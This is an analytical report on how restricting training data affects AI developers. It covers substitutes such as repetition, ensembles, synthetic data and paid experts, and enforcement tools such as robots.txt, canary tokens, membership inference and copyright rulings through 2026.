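Meta had a strong incentive to make up for the missing labels, since it expected to lose about $10 billion in advertising revenue in the year after the rule. One response was Meta Lattice, a model architecture that Meta designed for conditions with "access to less granular data". Lattice learns from several services and advertising goals at once, so patterns in abundant data, such as clicks, can help it predict outcomes for which it has few examples.

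Later models use more compute and more first-party data. Meta (2025) says its Generative Ads Recommendation Model (GEM) is four times as efficient as its original ranking models at improving ad results with a given amount of data and compute. Meta (2026) reports that it doubled the number of GPUs used to train GEM in the last quarter of 2025. It also gave its system longer records of user behavior and more data on what people do on Instagram. Together, these changes raised ad clicks on Facebook by 3.5 percent and conversions on Instagram by more than 1 percent.

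These results show that Meta's advertising models kept improving, but they only compare new models with older ones. Testing whether the company has fully recovered would require comparing a current model with an identical one that also had the missing purchase labels. Meta would probably have built better models without Apple's rule, and those models might have gained even more from the extra labels.

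Evidence on whether advertisers recovered is mixed. Krouse and Varnham O'Regan, in *Facebook Advertisers Unexpectedly See Recovery After Apple Mess*, reported an improvement after one app maker had earlier cut his spending on ads for iPhone users by about 90 percent. But in Aridor and Che's data, the cost per recorded purchase was still higher when the data ended in October 2022. The revenue gap that Aridor and colleagues found opened over about three months and then changed little for the rest of the 18 months they studied.

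Companies also looked for other ways to identify people. Among the older apps that Kesler followed until 2025, the share that disclosed collecting data tied to an identified user rose from 10.4 to 24.1 percent. More apps were filling in Apple's privacy labels by then, so better disclosure may explain some of the increase. But apps launched after the rule also reported collecting more contact information, such as names and email addresses, which can help companies recognize the same person in different places.

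Businesses still send Meta information about what people do elsewhere, including what they buy on other websites. EMARKETER's *Meta expands use of off-site data to personalize feeds* reports that Meta now also uses this information to choose posts and inform its AI's answers. Meta has therefore replaced some of what it lost with better models and other data, but no public study measures how much.

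### Shorter search logs

Search engines also learn from logs of past searches and clicks, which supply the training labels. If most people who search for a phrase skip the first two results and choose the third, the engine can learn to put that page first.

Chiou and Tucker (2017), in *Search Engines and Data Retention*, studied what happened when companies changed how long they kept search logs, partly under pressure from European regulators. Yahoo cut the period from 13 months to 3 and later extended it to 18, while Microsoft cut it for Bing from 18 months to 6. Chiou and Tucker judged accuracy by what users did next, since someone who searches again has probably not found what they wanted. They found little evidence that keeping logs for a shorter time made results less accurate.

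This was a mild restriction. The companies lost their oldest records, which contained the least information about current events and new websites, and kept a steady supply of recent ones. Much of the change also consisted of removing information that identified users, so the companies could still train their engines on general patterns in the old searches.

*How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2022) found a clearer benefit from more data. It compared a small search engine with Google. Their results were of similar quality when the small engine had enough data, and the difference in overall quality came from less popular searches. An experiment that kept the small engine's algorithm the same and varied the amount of data confirmed this.

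A simple calculation shows why shorter logs harm predictions more for rare queries. Suppose a search engine estimates how often people choose a particular page after a given search, and the true figure is 30 percent. With n past searches, the standard error (the typical size of the mistake) is √(0.3 × 0.7/n). The table uses invented numbers of searches and Yahoo's cut from 13 months of logs to 3.

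| Query | Searches per month | Standard error with 13 months of logs | Standard error with 3 months of logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow's weather | 100,000 | 0.04 percentage points | 0.08 percentage points |
| A part for a discontinued dishwasher | 4 | 6.4 percentage points | 13.2 percentage points |

The cut roughly doubles the error for both queries. The engine's estimate for the weather query is still almost exact. For the dishwasher part, suppose people choose the second-best page 20 percent of the time. The ten-point gap between the two pages was larger than the typical error before the cut and is smaller after it, so the engine could easily rank the wrong page first. Common queries dominate any average over all searches, so a measure like Chiou and Tucker's could miss this loss.

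Restricting data can make other prediction systems worse too. Wernerfelt and colleagues cite three field experiments that restricted the data behind online shopping recommendations or search suggestions, and all three found economically meaningful effects.

The same diminishing returns limit what users can achieve by withholding data together. Vincent, Hecht and Sen (*Data Strikes*, 2019) simulated people withdrawing their ratings from a movie recommendation system. They found that strikes could make the recommendations worse, but a small strike has little effect because the remaining users' ratings contain most of the same patterns. Such a simulation also leaves out the new models and substitute data that a company like Meta would use in response.

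### What carries over to language models

After Apple's rule, Meta still had a record of who saw each ad but often lacked the label, which was whether that person bought the product. In pre-training, the next token is the label, so a restriction on text removes examples and labels together. The advertising studies are therefore a poor guide to how such a restriction would affect pre-training.

Post-training is more similar to advertising. Only a specialist can grade a model's work on some legal and medical tasks. If a restriction cut off those grades, the developer could use ratings from ordinary users instead, much as Meta could optimize for clicks instead of purchases. In Wernerfelt and colleagues' experiment, optimizing for clicks still produced about three-quarters as many extra customers per dollar as optimizing for purchases. That proportion would not apply to a language model, but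 the experiment suggests that a developer could keep part of the benefit of the specialists' grades. However, the model might learn to give answers that users like even when a specialist would mark them wrong.

Losing a label, like losing a page of text, matters most when no other source contains the same information. Only a few companies know whether a particular person bought a particular pair of shoes, and last year's purchases may not show what that person wants today. Language model developers would have a similar problem if they lost access to the only current records of how engineers repair a new machine.

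Advertising models also need fresh data more urgently than most language models do, because they predict what individuals will do next, and people's interests and the products on sale change from week to week. The rules of algebra and most of a programming language stay the same, so a language model that has learned them can keep using them after a restriction begins. Its developer might notice the missing data only when training a successor or when the model has to answer questions about recent events.

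The advertising and search restrictions were also partial. Meta kept the purchase labels from Android, browsers and consenting users, and search engines kept their recent logs. Because data has diminishing returns, the first data a company loses usually matters least, so scaling up these results in proportion would not reliably estimate the effect of a complete cutoff. In the search example, cutting the logs from 13 months to 3 makes almost no difference to the weather query, but deleting the remaining 3 months would leave the engine with no record of which page people choose.

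## How to tell whether developers can replace the lost data

The earlier estimates of delay assumed that a developer reads whatever text remains once and does nothing about the rest. A real developer would look for substitutes. To find out how good a substitute is, a researcher can train three models with the same compute: one on all the data, one on what the restriction leaves, and one on the remainder plus the substitute. The share of the damage that the substitute repairs is

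(L<sub>remainder</sub> − L<sub>substitute</sub>) / (L<sub>remainder</sub> − L<sub>full</sub>)

where L is each model's loss. This share is usually high when developers have lost only volume and low when they have lost a unique source.

### Reading the same text again

The easiest substitute for lost data is to repeat the data that remains. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* mainly studies this approach, using more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters. Some were trained on the same text as many as 1,500 times. One model with 8.7 billion parameters was trained on 44 billion tokens four times, and its loss was only 0.5 percent higher than that of an otherwise identical model trained once on 178 billion different tokens.

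The researchers fitted a formula for what repeated text is worth:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e<sup>−R/R*</sup>)

U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of times the model rereads them after the first pass. R*, estimated at about 15, determines how quickly rereading loses value. D′ is the amount of fresh text that would have trained the model equally well. The table applies the formula to the model in the earlier example, which was meant to train on 15 trillion tokens.

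| Data lost | Passes needed to reach 15 trillion tokens | Equivalent in fresh text | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 14.8 trillion | 98% |
| 75% | 4 | 13.9 trillion | 93% |
| 87% (only the Common Pile is left) | 7.5 | 12.5 trillion | 84% |
| 95% | 20 | 8.8 trillion | 59% |
| 99% | 100 | 2.4 trillion | 16% |

A developer that lost half its data and repeated the rest would therefore have almost as much effective text as before. With the 2024 refit of the Chinchilla equation, the shortfall adds only 0.0002 to the model's loss, compared with 0.009 without repetition. A companion formula, which gives parameters less weight when a model is large for its amount of unique text, brings the total to about 0.001. Repetition thus removes nearly nine-tenths of the added loss without extra training compute, because the model still processes 15 trillion tokens. If efficiency doubles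 every six to eight months, the delay falls from two or three months to a little over one. With the published 2022 constants, it falls from more than a year to about a month and a half.

These figures are probably optimistic. A 0.5 percent increase on a loss of about 1.9 is 0.009, as much as the refit predicts for losing half the data with no repetition. The developer may also be repeating its text already. If it planned to train on 15 trillion tokens four times and now has to train on half of them eight times, its effective data falls by 11 percent instead of 2 percent.

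The benefit of repeating text is also limited. Under the formula, any number of passes over the same text is worth at most one pass over 16 times as much unique text, so losing half the text halves the limit. If a developer's compute grows fourfold each year and it splits the growth evenly between model size and data, its training tokens double annually, so it would reach the lower limit a year sooner. A restriction that delays a developer by a month at first could cause a much longer delay a few years later.

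The same researchers found that a developer can also stretch its text by mixing in Python code, which could double the effective number of tokens even when the models were tested only on ordinary language. Another option is to relax the filters, as described earlier. Keeping only the best pages and training on them dozens of times works worse than using a larger, rougher collection, according to *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), an experiment that compared gains from better data with gains from better models.

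### Spending compute to learn more from less text

Models trained by ordinary methods learn much less from a small corpus than they could. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how good a model could become if data were fixed and compute were unlimited. They used only 200 million tokens of web text.

1. They trained models with standard settings, repeating the text and increasing the number of parameters. Beyond a certain point both changes made the models worse, because the models began to memorize the training text and predicted new text less well. This is called overfitting. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.
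2. They increased weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step and so makes memorizing harder. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With it, larger models kept getting better.
3. They trained several models on the same text, each with different random starting values and a different order of documents, and averaged their predictions. Such a group is an ensemble. Its members pick up somewhat different patterns, and three models of 300 million parameters outperformed the estimated limit for a single model of any size.
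4. They used distillation to avoid running the whole ensemble for every prediction. Eight models jointly generated new text, and a single model of 300 million parameters trained on this text mixed with the original. It kept 83 percent of the ensemble's advantage.

"Pre-training under infinite compute" measures each gain by how much more data the standard method would need to do as well. Its best-known result, 5.17 times, is an extrapolation to infinitely many models of infinite size.

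| Method | Best models they trained | Extrapolated limit |
|---|---|---|
| Higher weight decay | 2.09 times | 2.29 times |
| Higher weight decay and ensembles | 3.75 times | 5.17 times |

If the measured gains held for leading models, a developer that had been using standard methods could make up for losing half its text by using higher weight decay and a larger model. With ensembles, it could make up for losing 73 percent.

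Replacing data this way takes much more compute. The best ensemble consisted of five models, each with 140 times as many parameters as Chinchilla's proportions would give for so little text. Under the researchers' rule for ensembles, each model would have read the text 16 times. Together, these factors mean the ensemble took about 11,000 times as much compute as one pass through the text by a single model of the size Chinchilla's proportions give. A company whose compute grows fourfold a year would need nearly seven years to increase it that much. The increase over the baseline was smaller, since the baseline models were also large and repeated their text, but nobody could apply the full method to a leading model today.

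Kim and colleagues got a larger gain in mathematics. They continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained on the full collection of 73 billion tokens scored 39.2 percent. They estimated a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. Part of this came from better tuning, because the model trained on the full collection used another team's settings. Reducing the batch size alone, the amount of text a model processes between updates, raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 34.5 percent. The estimate also excludes the much larger general corpus on which all the models had already trained.

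Later work has reduced the compute needed for many-pass training. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.8-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens. Their method repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the model, and saves a copy at every low point, so not every member of the ensemble has to be trained from scratch. Each new copy also learns from the predictions of the one before it, and a final step sets how much weight each copy gets. The method needed about 56 passes to match an ordinary ensemble that had used 256.

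The researchers estimated that training with 960 passes was 12.9 times as data-efficient as a standard baseline. Training with 256 passes was already about 12 times as efficient, so nearly quadrupling the training added very little.

Both experiments were tiny. The model in the earlier example trains on 75,000 times as much text as Kim and colleagues used in their main experiment. They repeated it with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found that the advantage stayed about the same. That is some evidence that it would hold at larger scales, but the model in the example still trains on more than 9,000 times as much text. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many training improvements do little or even harm in small runs and become more valuable in large ones. Others might help in small runs and become less valuable in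 large ones. Only a much larger experiment could show how weight decay and ensembles behave.

### Synthetic data and model collapse

A developer can produce synthetic text by having a model write freely or rewrite existing documents, for example by turning a web page into questions and answers. The developer can then filter the output. The main cost is running the model, and the main danger is model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output gradually get worse.

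Collapse can happen even if every model exactly reproduces the frequencies in its training data. Suppose a fact appears in one document in a million, and a developer samples a million documents from such a model. The chance that none contains the fact is (1 − 10<sup>−6</sup>)<sup>1,000,000</sup>, or 37 percent. A new model that trains only on that sample can't learn the fact, and neither can its successors. If each model trains only on a million documents from the previous one, the fact has an 84 percent chance of vanishing within ten generations. Common facts survive, so the text becomes more and more typical.

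The calculation also suggests that developers can avoid collapse by keeping the original documents in the training set, so that the next model can always learn the fact from them. Kim and colleagues cite several papers that found self-generated text harmful, but they found that it helped when mixed with real text. They trained a model with 300 million parameters, had it generate text without any prompt, and trained a second model of the same size from scratch on the real and generated text. The second model clearly outperformed the first, and roughly matched the estimated best performance of a single model of any size trained on the real text alone.

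This is surprising, since the teacher learned only from the original 200 million tokens. One explanation, which Kim and colleagues take from earlier theoretical work, is that the student combines what the teacher learned with what it learns itself, much like an ensemble of two models. Mandal and colleagues describe another mechanism for methods that train the student on the teacher's full probabilities for the next word. A page containing "cold winter" shows only that "winter" followed "cold". A teacher might also give some probability to "night" and almost none to "spoon", and the student can learn from this which words are similar.

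Both explanations concern getting more out of text the developer already has. Synthetic data made this way is a good substitute for lost volume, but it can't restore a medical database that the teacher never trained on. An experiment has to use a teacher that hasn't learned from the withdrawn text. Otherwise, the teacher's output may carry some of the lost knowledge into the student, and the test would measure how well developers can get around the restriction with an exempt model trained before it took effect, rather than how well they could manage without the data.

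The K2 Team and OpenAI both use synthetic data, but neither of their reports compares the finished model with one trained on an equal amount of new human text. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data. They note that progress in pre-training would stall if synthetic data had limited benefits, because selecting better data from a fixed internet can bring only limited gains. But they say they have no particular reason to expect this.

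### Tasks that a computer can check

In reinforcement learning, a developer can do without human examples if a program can check whether an answer is correct. Tests can check code by running it, and a proof checker can verify every step of a proof. People supply the problems and the checker, and the model makes repeated attempts until it finds the worked solutions, which would otherwise be the expensive part.

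The amount of compute needed depends on how often the model succeeds. If a model with a trillion parameters writes 10,000 tokens per attempt and uses two operations per parameter for each token, one attempt takes 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations. If one attempt in ten works, each success takes 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations on average. If one in a million works, each takes 2 × 10<sup>22</sup>, and about 4,500 successes would use as much compute as all of the pre-training in the earlier example. If the model never succeeds, there is nothing to reinforce, so developers need either easier problems that lead up to the hard ones or some human demonstrations to start from.

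The earlier comparison of GPT-4o and o3 suggests that this kind of training can produce large gains without better pre-training. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan also found that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased capability while hardly changing loss, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

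The gains may not extend far beyond what the training rewards. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that capabilities began rising faster around the time developers introduced reasoning models. The one measure that showed no acceleration was based on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test that allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. The limit on attempts may also hold back models that do well by trying many things, so the result is only weak evidence that the training transfers poorly.

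Reinforcement learning also depends on data from earlier training. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes pre-training as the stage that gives a model knowledge and post-training as the stage that lets the model use it. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can create new abilities or mostly makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach. In either case, a model can't learn the side effects of a new drug from a program that checks computer code, because that requires a record of what happened to patients.

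One respondent to the licensing post feared that restricting web text might push developers toward reinforcement learning. Lorica reports that Anthropic raised a similar concern about limits on pre-training loss, because reinforcement learning has its own alignment problems.

### Paying people to produce data

People can write down things that no available text contains, but they write far too slowly to replace web text in bulk. Suppose a writer is paid $50 an hour and produces 750 finished words, or about 1,000 tokens, in that time. Replacing the 7.5 trillion tokens lost in the earlier example would take 7.5 billion hours, or nearly four million people writing full-time for a year. It would cost $375 billion, about nine times what Anthropic spends on compute in a year.

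Post-training needs much less data than pretraining. If a specialist takes five hours to write and check a difficult task and charges $200 an hour, 10,000 tasks cost $10 million, which even a fairly small AI company might afford. Specialist vendors already organize much of this work. Finding enough people with the right knowledge is therefore a bigger obstacle than the price, especially in fields where only a few hundred people have it.

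Developers can't replace lost data by paying experts to write it when the data is a record of events. A developer can hire a cardiologist to explain how to treat a patient or to grade a model's answer. But the cardiologist can't write down what would have happened to 100,000 patients under two different treatments, because that data comes from having treated the patients.

To test whether paid experts can replace a lost source, researchers could remove a specialist archive from a model's training data and pay experts to write about the same topics. They could then measure how much they must spend before the model answers new questions as well as one trained on the archive. No public experiment has measured this for a leading model.

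### The faster fall in loss during 2026

Using figures Pachocki published, Cotra and Denain, at the evaluation organization METR, calculated with a colleague that OpenAI's pre-training loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The factor depends on how one fits the trend, and Techkoll gives METR's range as four to ten. If developers were running out of useful text and substitutes worked badly, the decline should have slowed by now.

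This is strong evidence that a shortage of text had not already stopped progress at OpenAI. By then the company had lost access to many websites because their owners had blocked its crawler, yet its models still improved faster. But OpenAI did not publish the information needed to explain why. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute. Without that, readers can't tell whether the improvement came from larger training runs or better methods. They would also need to know how many unique tokens each model was trained on, how many times those tokens were repeated and how much of the text was synthetic.

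The earlier slowdown may also have had little to do with data. gw attributes the change to OpenAI recovering from two years of trouble with scaling up, and notes that five or six months passed between the first of the new models and GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, so OpenAI had time to scale up at least once more. On this account, OpenAI had spare compute and untested improvements, and a shortage of text was never the main obstacle.

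The choice of test matters too. OpenAI measured loss on its own code, and code is one of the easiest kinds of text to supplement, because programs can generate and check it. A developer that put more code into its training data would lower this loss even if its models became no better at predicting medical or historical text. Mowshowitz also reports that the figures may not fully correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens, and that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz considers an artifact unlikely but notes that the test set was small.

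Other evidence for the acceleration is weaker. According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, and that two broad indexes of capability show no matching change. As a hypothesis, three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use the tokens they write while solving a problem. Improvements in that skill could have raised test scores in the years when loss barely moved, so scores would not have jumped suddenly in 2026.

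Any forecast depends heavily on what caused the recent speedup in loss reduction. overfeed.news reports that OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Its models began to produce major results in mathematics at 0.76. Going from there to 0.69 would take about five months at the recent rate and more than three years at the earlier one. A data restriction could push developers back toward the slower rate if the recent one depends on new human text, but it might hardly matter if the recent rate comes from compute and better methods. OpenAI could largely settle which explanation is right by using its current methods to train two smaller models, one with half as much unique text as the other, and publishing both losses.

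### A tax paid in compute

Where these substitutes work, a data restriction means that developers need more compute. In the example with half the data gone, reading the remaining text twice and making the model about 13 percent larger would bring the model's loss back to its original level. A company with spare chips can do this and release its model on schedule. A company whose chips are all in use has to train for longer, take chips from other projects or accept a worse model. On a three-month training run, 13 percent more compute means about twelve extra days.

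The compute needed to replace lost data rises steeply as the restriction removes more of it. Training on the same data again loses most of its value after about 16 passes, and the methods that go further can multiply the compute needed for training by hundreds or thousands. Developers would also want to run many small experiments to find the best mixture of old, synthetic and purchased data. Patel and Han relay the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated AI researchers could do much of this testing. A company with plenty of chips could then turn compute into better data faster than its rivals.

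The burden therefore falls most heavily on a developer that needs the missing text to compete at the frontier and can't get more chips. A general restriction on volume would thus do little to slow the best-equipped companies unless a government also limited their compute. Some small developers may also barely be affected. One with only enough compute to process 3 trillion tokens loses no volume if 7.5 trillion remain, though the rule could still remove a source it particularly needs.

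The hardest data to replace is a current record of events that only one holder has and that no program can check. Examples include patients' outcomes under a new treatment, customers' purchases, faults that engineers find in a new machine, and footage from a battlefield where tactics keep changing. A developer without such a record has no copy to train on repeatedly, no model that can reproduce its contents, and no expert who could write it from memory. The developer has to persuade the holder to share the record or gather a similar one itself by treating patients, selling goods, or running machines.

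## How to tell whether a restriction can be enforced

A developer that can't replace restricted data may use it anyway. Others are more likely to notice when the developer collects the data than when it trains on it. A website's operator can see a crawler arrive but not what the developer does with the pages afterwards, and a finished model contains no list of the texts it was trained on. Rules about public data therefore depend mostly on developers' honesty or on lawsuits that take years. Rules about unpublished data with few holders are easier to enforce.

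### Barriers at the source

A website has four main ways to keep developers out.

- Robots.txt asks crawlers to stay away but cannot stop them. The technical standard, which Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, quote, says that these rules "are not a form of access authorization".
- Terms of service are a contract, and they can forbid training while allowing people to read. Most crawlers ignore them. A site that discovers a breach may be able to sue.
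- A login requirement makes the server refuse anyone without an account. Account holders can still copy what they see. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, the legal-search startup ROSS tried to enter Westlaw with the credentials of a law firm that had invested in it, and one employee used a student account.
- Paid crawling makes the server refuse a bot until its operator pays. TollBit, which sells this service, reported in *State of the AI Bots* (2025) that visits to its paywall rose about 360 percent in one quarter. Those are requests that reached the paywall, which may not have led to payments.

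A website that blocks training crawlers may also disappear from search results, because more than a third of classified crawler requests come from bots that serve several purposes, according to *terms.txt* (2026).

### How much of the web has closed

In the best-known measurement, *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) examined 14,000 web domains behind three public training corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, and used archived robots.txt files to see when each site began restricting crawlers. The share of tokens in these corpora from sites that fully blocked at least one AI organization's crawler rose from about 1 percent in mid-2023 to 5 to 7 percent by April 2024. Among the largest and best-maintained sites, the share rose from under 3 percent to between 20 and 33 percent in a year. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45 percent of C4.

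The robots.txt figures overstate how much any one developer lost, because a site counted as restricted even if it blocked only one company. On C4's largest sites, blocks against OpenAI covered 25.9 percent of the tokens, blocks against Anthropic 13.3 percent, and blocks against Meta 4.1 percent.

Later surveys got widely different results because they covered different kinds of site. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) and *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), by the scraping company Zyte, covered popular sites. Mehri and colleagues sampled software and finance startups, which want people to find their sites. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) covered every domain that Common Crawl had recently recorded in five European countries.

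| Survey | Sites | Share that block or opt out |
|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | The million most popular | 9.5% block Common Crawl's crawler |
| Zyte | Popular sites | 12.7% block AI crawlers by name; another 27.2% block all bots |
| Mehri and colleagues | 569 startups | 3.2% block at least one training crawler |
| Lawenda | 3.4 million in five European countries | 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic |

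These surveys count each site once, whether it is a newspaper archive with a million pages or a plumber's home page. The valuable sites are much more likely to have opted out. Of the 131 German sites in the world's top 10,000, 31.3 percent had done so.

Lists drawn from Common Crawl also miss some sites that opt out, because its crawler obeys robots.txt and rarely records a site that blocks it. Lawenda tested this with a random sample from Slovakia's domain registry and found that 4.30 percent of sites opted out, compared with 2.94 percent on the Common Crawl list.

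Many website owners did not choose to opt out of AI training themselves. One e-commerce platform, Shoptet, wrote at least 70 percent of the opt-outs on the Czech and Slovak lists, and it appears to have added them all in one release in August or September 2026. Opt-outs that a platform switches on by default reached 60 to 95 percent of its sites, while those that owners had to switch on reached at most 2.1 percent. A government that wanted more sites to refuse training could therefore get more opt-outs by persuading a few platforms than by informing millions of owners. It is still unclear whether a default counts as the owner's own decision under European copyright law.

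### Whether crawlers obey

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested compliance by changing the robots.txt file on a busy university website every two weeks. The strictest version disallowed everything for most bots, so a compliant bot would request only robots.txt. All requests from OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot complied. Only 2.8 percent of requests from ByteDance's Bytespider did, and only 1.1 percent of those from headless browsers, which are programs that load pages without displaying them and often conceal who runs them. Across all bot categories, average compliance was 62 percent for instructions to slow down and 26 percent for instructions to stay out.

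The experiment covered only one website and identified bots by the names they gave. An impostor can use the name of a bot that the site allows, which makes an honest company look guilty. A company can also send a crawler that gives no name, so the site can't tell who sent it. Digiday reports that many scrapers are indistinguishable from human visitors.

TollBit's figures suggest that AI bots' compliance with robots.txt got worse during 2025. In the second quarter, 13.26 percent of their requests bypassed it, about four times the earlier rate. *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use* (Macpherson and Tumadóttir, 2026) cites a TollBit report that put violations at 30 percent in the second half of the year. TollBit has a commercial interest in the problem, and many of these bots fetch a page because a user has asked a chatbot about it, not to collect training data. Relevant Audience's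 *TollBit finds 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached URLs* reports that, according to OpenAI's documentation, robots.txt may not apply to such visits. A regulator would have to separate these visits from training-data collection before treating a high violation rate as evidence of unauthorized training.

### Copies that developers already have

Even if everyone obeyed the restrictions, old copies of the data would still be in use. The pages in C4 date from April 2019, and the newest pages in RefinedWeb and Dolma date from February 2023 and June 2023. Most of the restrictions that Longpre and colleagues measured therefore came after all three corpora were complete. By then people had downloaded each corpus at least 100,000 times, and nobody has a list of who holds the copies.

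A developer can also receive restricted material from a contractor. ROSS hired LegalEase to write its training memos, and LegalEase used a subcontractor. On appeal, ROSS did not dispute that it was responsible for their copying. A restriction can therefore be enforced through a chain of suppliers, but only if someone reconstructs the chain.

### Proving what a model learned from

The canary tokens that Hausenloy and colleagues propose give the clearest evidence that a model was trained on a particular text. Suppose a publisher generates 1,000 random strings, hides one in an article and keeps the other 999 secret. It later measures the probability a model assigns to each string. If the model wasn't trained on the article, the planted string has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking highest. The publisher can make false alarms rarer by generating more strings.

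Misses are much more common and harder to estimate. A model may not memorize a string that it saw once, a developer can filter out text that looks random, and many commercial services don't provide the probabilities that the test needs. A positive result also doesn't show how the developer got the article, since another site may have republished it.

It is too late to plant a canary in text that has already been published. Membership inference tests can instead look for signs that a model was trained on a passage, such as unusually accurate predictions of its words. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried several of these tests on models with up to 12 billion parameters. The tests barely beat guessing in most settings, because each passage is a tiny part of the training data and usually appears in training only a few times.

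Even a much better test would produce many false accusations. If a developer used 10 of the 1,000 documents in an archive, a test that flags 80 percent of used documents and 5 percent of unused ones would correctly flag about 8 and wrongly flag about 50, so about six out of seven accusations would be false.

A publisher can do better by running the test on its whole archive and comparing the results with those for similar articles it never published. If the test flags 8 percent of 1,000 published articles and 5 percent of 1,000 unpublished ones, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 100 tries. But the comparison is fair only if the two groups are alike. Other sites quote published articles, which makes those articles easier to predict even for a model that never saw the originals.

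Models sometimes repeat text from their training data. Dorrell reports in *The AI copyright question has no easy answers* that *The New York Times* has evidence that ChatGPT can reproduce some of the newspaper's articles almost word for word. Such copying is strong evidence that ChatGPT was trained on those articles, but it reveals little about the rest of the archive, because models memorize only a small part of their training text.

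Disclosure duties could spare owners from having to work out for themselves whether a developer used their data, but the European Union's training summaries are too coarse for this. Under the template, large developers name only the top tenth of the domains they crawled, ranked by amount of content, so the owner of a small site can't tell from the summary whether it was crawled. The Hungarian publisher Like Company had trouble proving that its work was used when it sued Google over the Gemini chatbot. Advocate General Szpunar advised the EU's Court of Justice that nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the company's articles (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026).

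Court discovery, which forces each side to hand over internal records, is far more revealing. In the ROSS case, the startup's own expert identified 2,830 memo questions that closely followed Westlaw's summaries, or headnotes. The trial judge reviewed them and found that ROSS had undeniably copied 2,243 headnotes. No test of the finished search engine could have produced that list. But to use discovery, an owner must already suspect enough to sue and be able to wait years for a result. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020 and did not win its appeal until September 2026. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reports that ROSS had already closed in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit. A large developer would have released several generations of models before the appeal was decided.

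### Orders to delete data or models

A regulator that proves a breach can order the developer to delete the data, or both the data and the models trained on it. The US Federal Trade Commission has done both. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo-storage app, delete face-recognition models built from users' photos. In 2022 it made WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, delete models built with children's data, and in 2023 it imposed a similar order on the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The Commission used this remedy only about ten times between 2019 and early 2024, and never against a large general-purpose model.

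Such an order is far more drastic for a leading developer. No method reliably removes one document's influence from a large model, so full compliance means retraining the model without that document, which could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The order would also destroy what the model learned from lawful data, which may be nearly everything it learned. Some copyright owners may want the models destroyed. González Salmerón (2025), in *Can Copyright Survive AI?*, quotes the legal scholar Pamela Samuelson, who sees in some of the lawsuits "a desire to destroy these models" and objects to using copyright law to do that.

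Deletion is also hard to verify, because the regulator has to trust the company's account of where the copies are. Deleting a model does not remove the synthetic text it has already generated to train later models.

### What courts had decided by December 2026

US law is still unsettled on whether training on copyrighted works is fair use, but two federal judges in California ruled on large language models in June 2025, and both mostly sided with the developers. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found training on lawfully acquired books highly transformative and compared it to the way writers learn by reading. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected that comparison because one person with a model can produce countless competing works. Meta won only because the plaintiffs presented so little evidence of market harm, and Chhabria wrote that such harm would often decide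 a case in favor of copyright owners.

The appeals court in the ROSS case was stricter about the purpose of training. ROSS argued that its users never saw the headnotes, which it used only in training. The court replied that both companies used the headnotes to help people find relevant law. ROSS could also have written its questions from about ten million free court opinions, but it copied headnotes because that was quicker. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," the court wrote. ROSS's search engine was not generative AI, but copyright lawyers expect others to test the court's reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

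EU law sets a clearer rule. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to respect copyright owners' reservations against text and data mining, but what counts as a reservation is disputed. Germany requires a machine-readable form, Poland also requires metadata, and Slovakia's law specifies no form. An Amsterdam court found a robots.txt file inadequate because it named only certain AI crawlers. Germany's Federal Court of Justice scheduled a hearing for September 2026 in a case about the LAION image dataset and had not ruled by October.

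In his nonbinding opinion of November 3, 2026, Szpunar treats the questions about training as hypothetical but answers them. He concludes that training involves copying protected works and reads the mining exception broadly enough to cover it. He is less favorable to Google on the chatbot's answers, which may infringe publishers' rights, according to Reuters' *Setback for Google* (2026).

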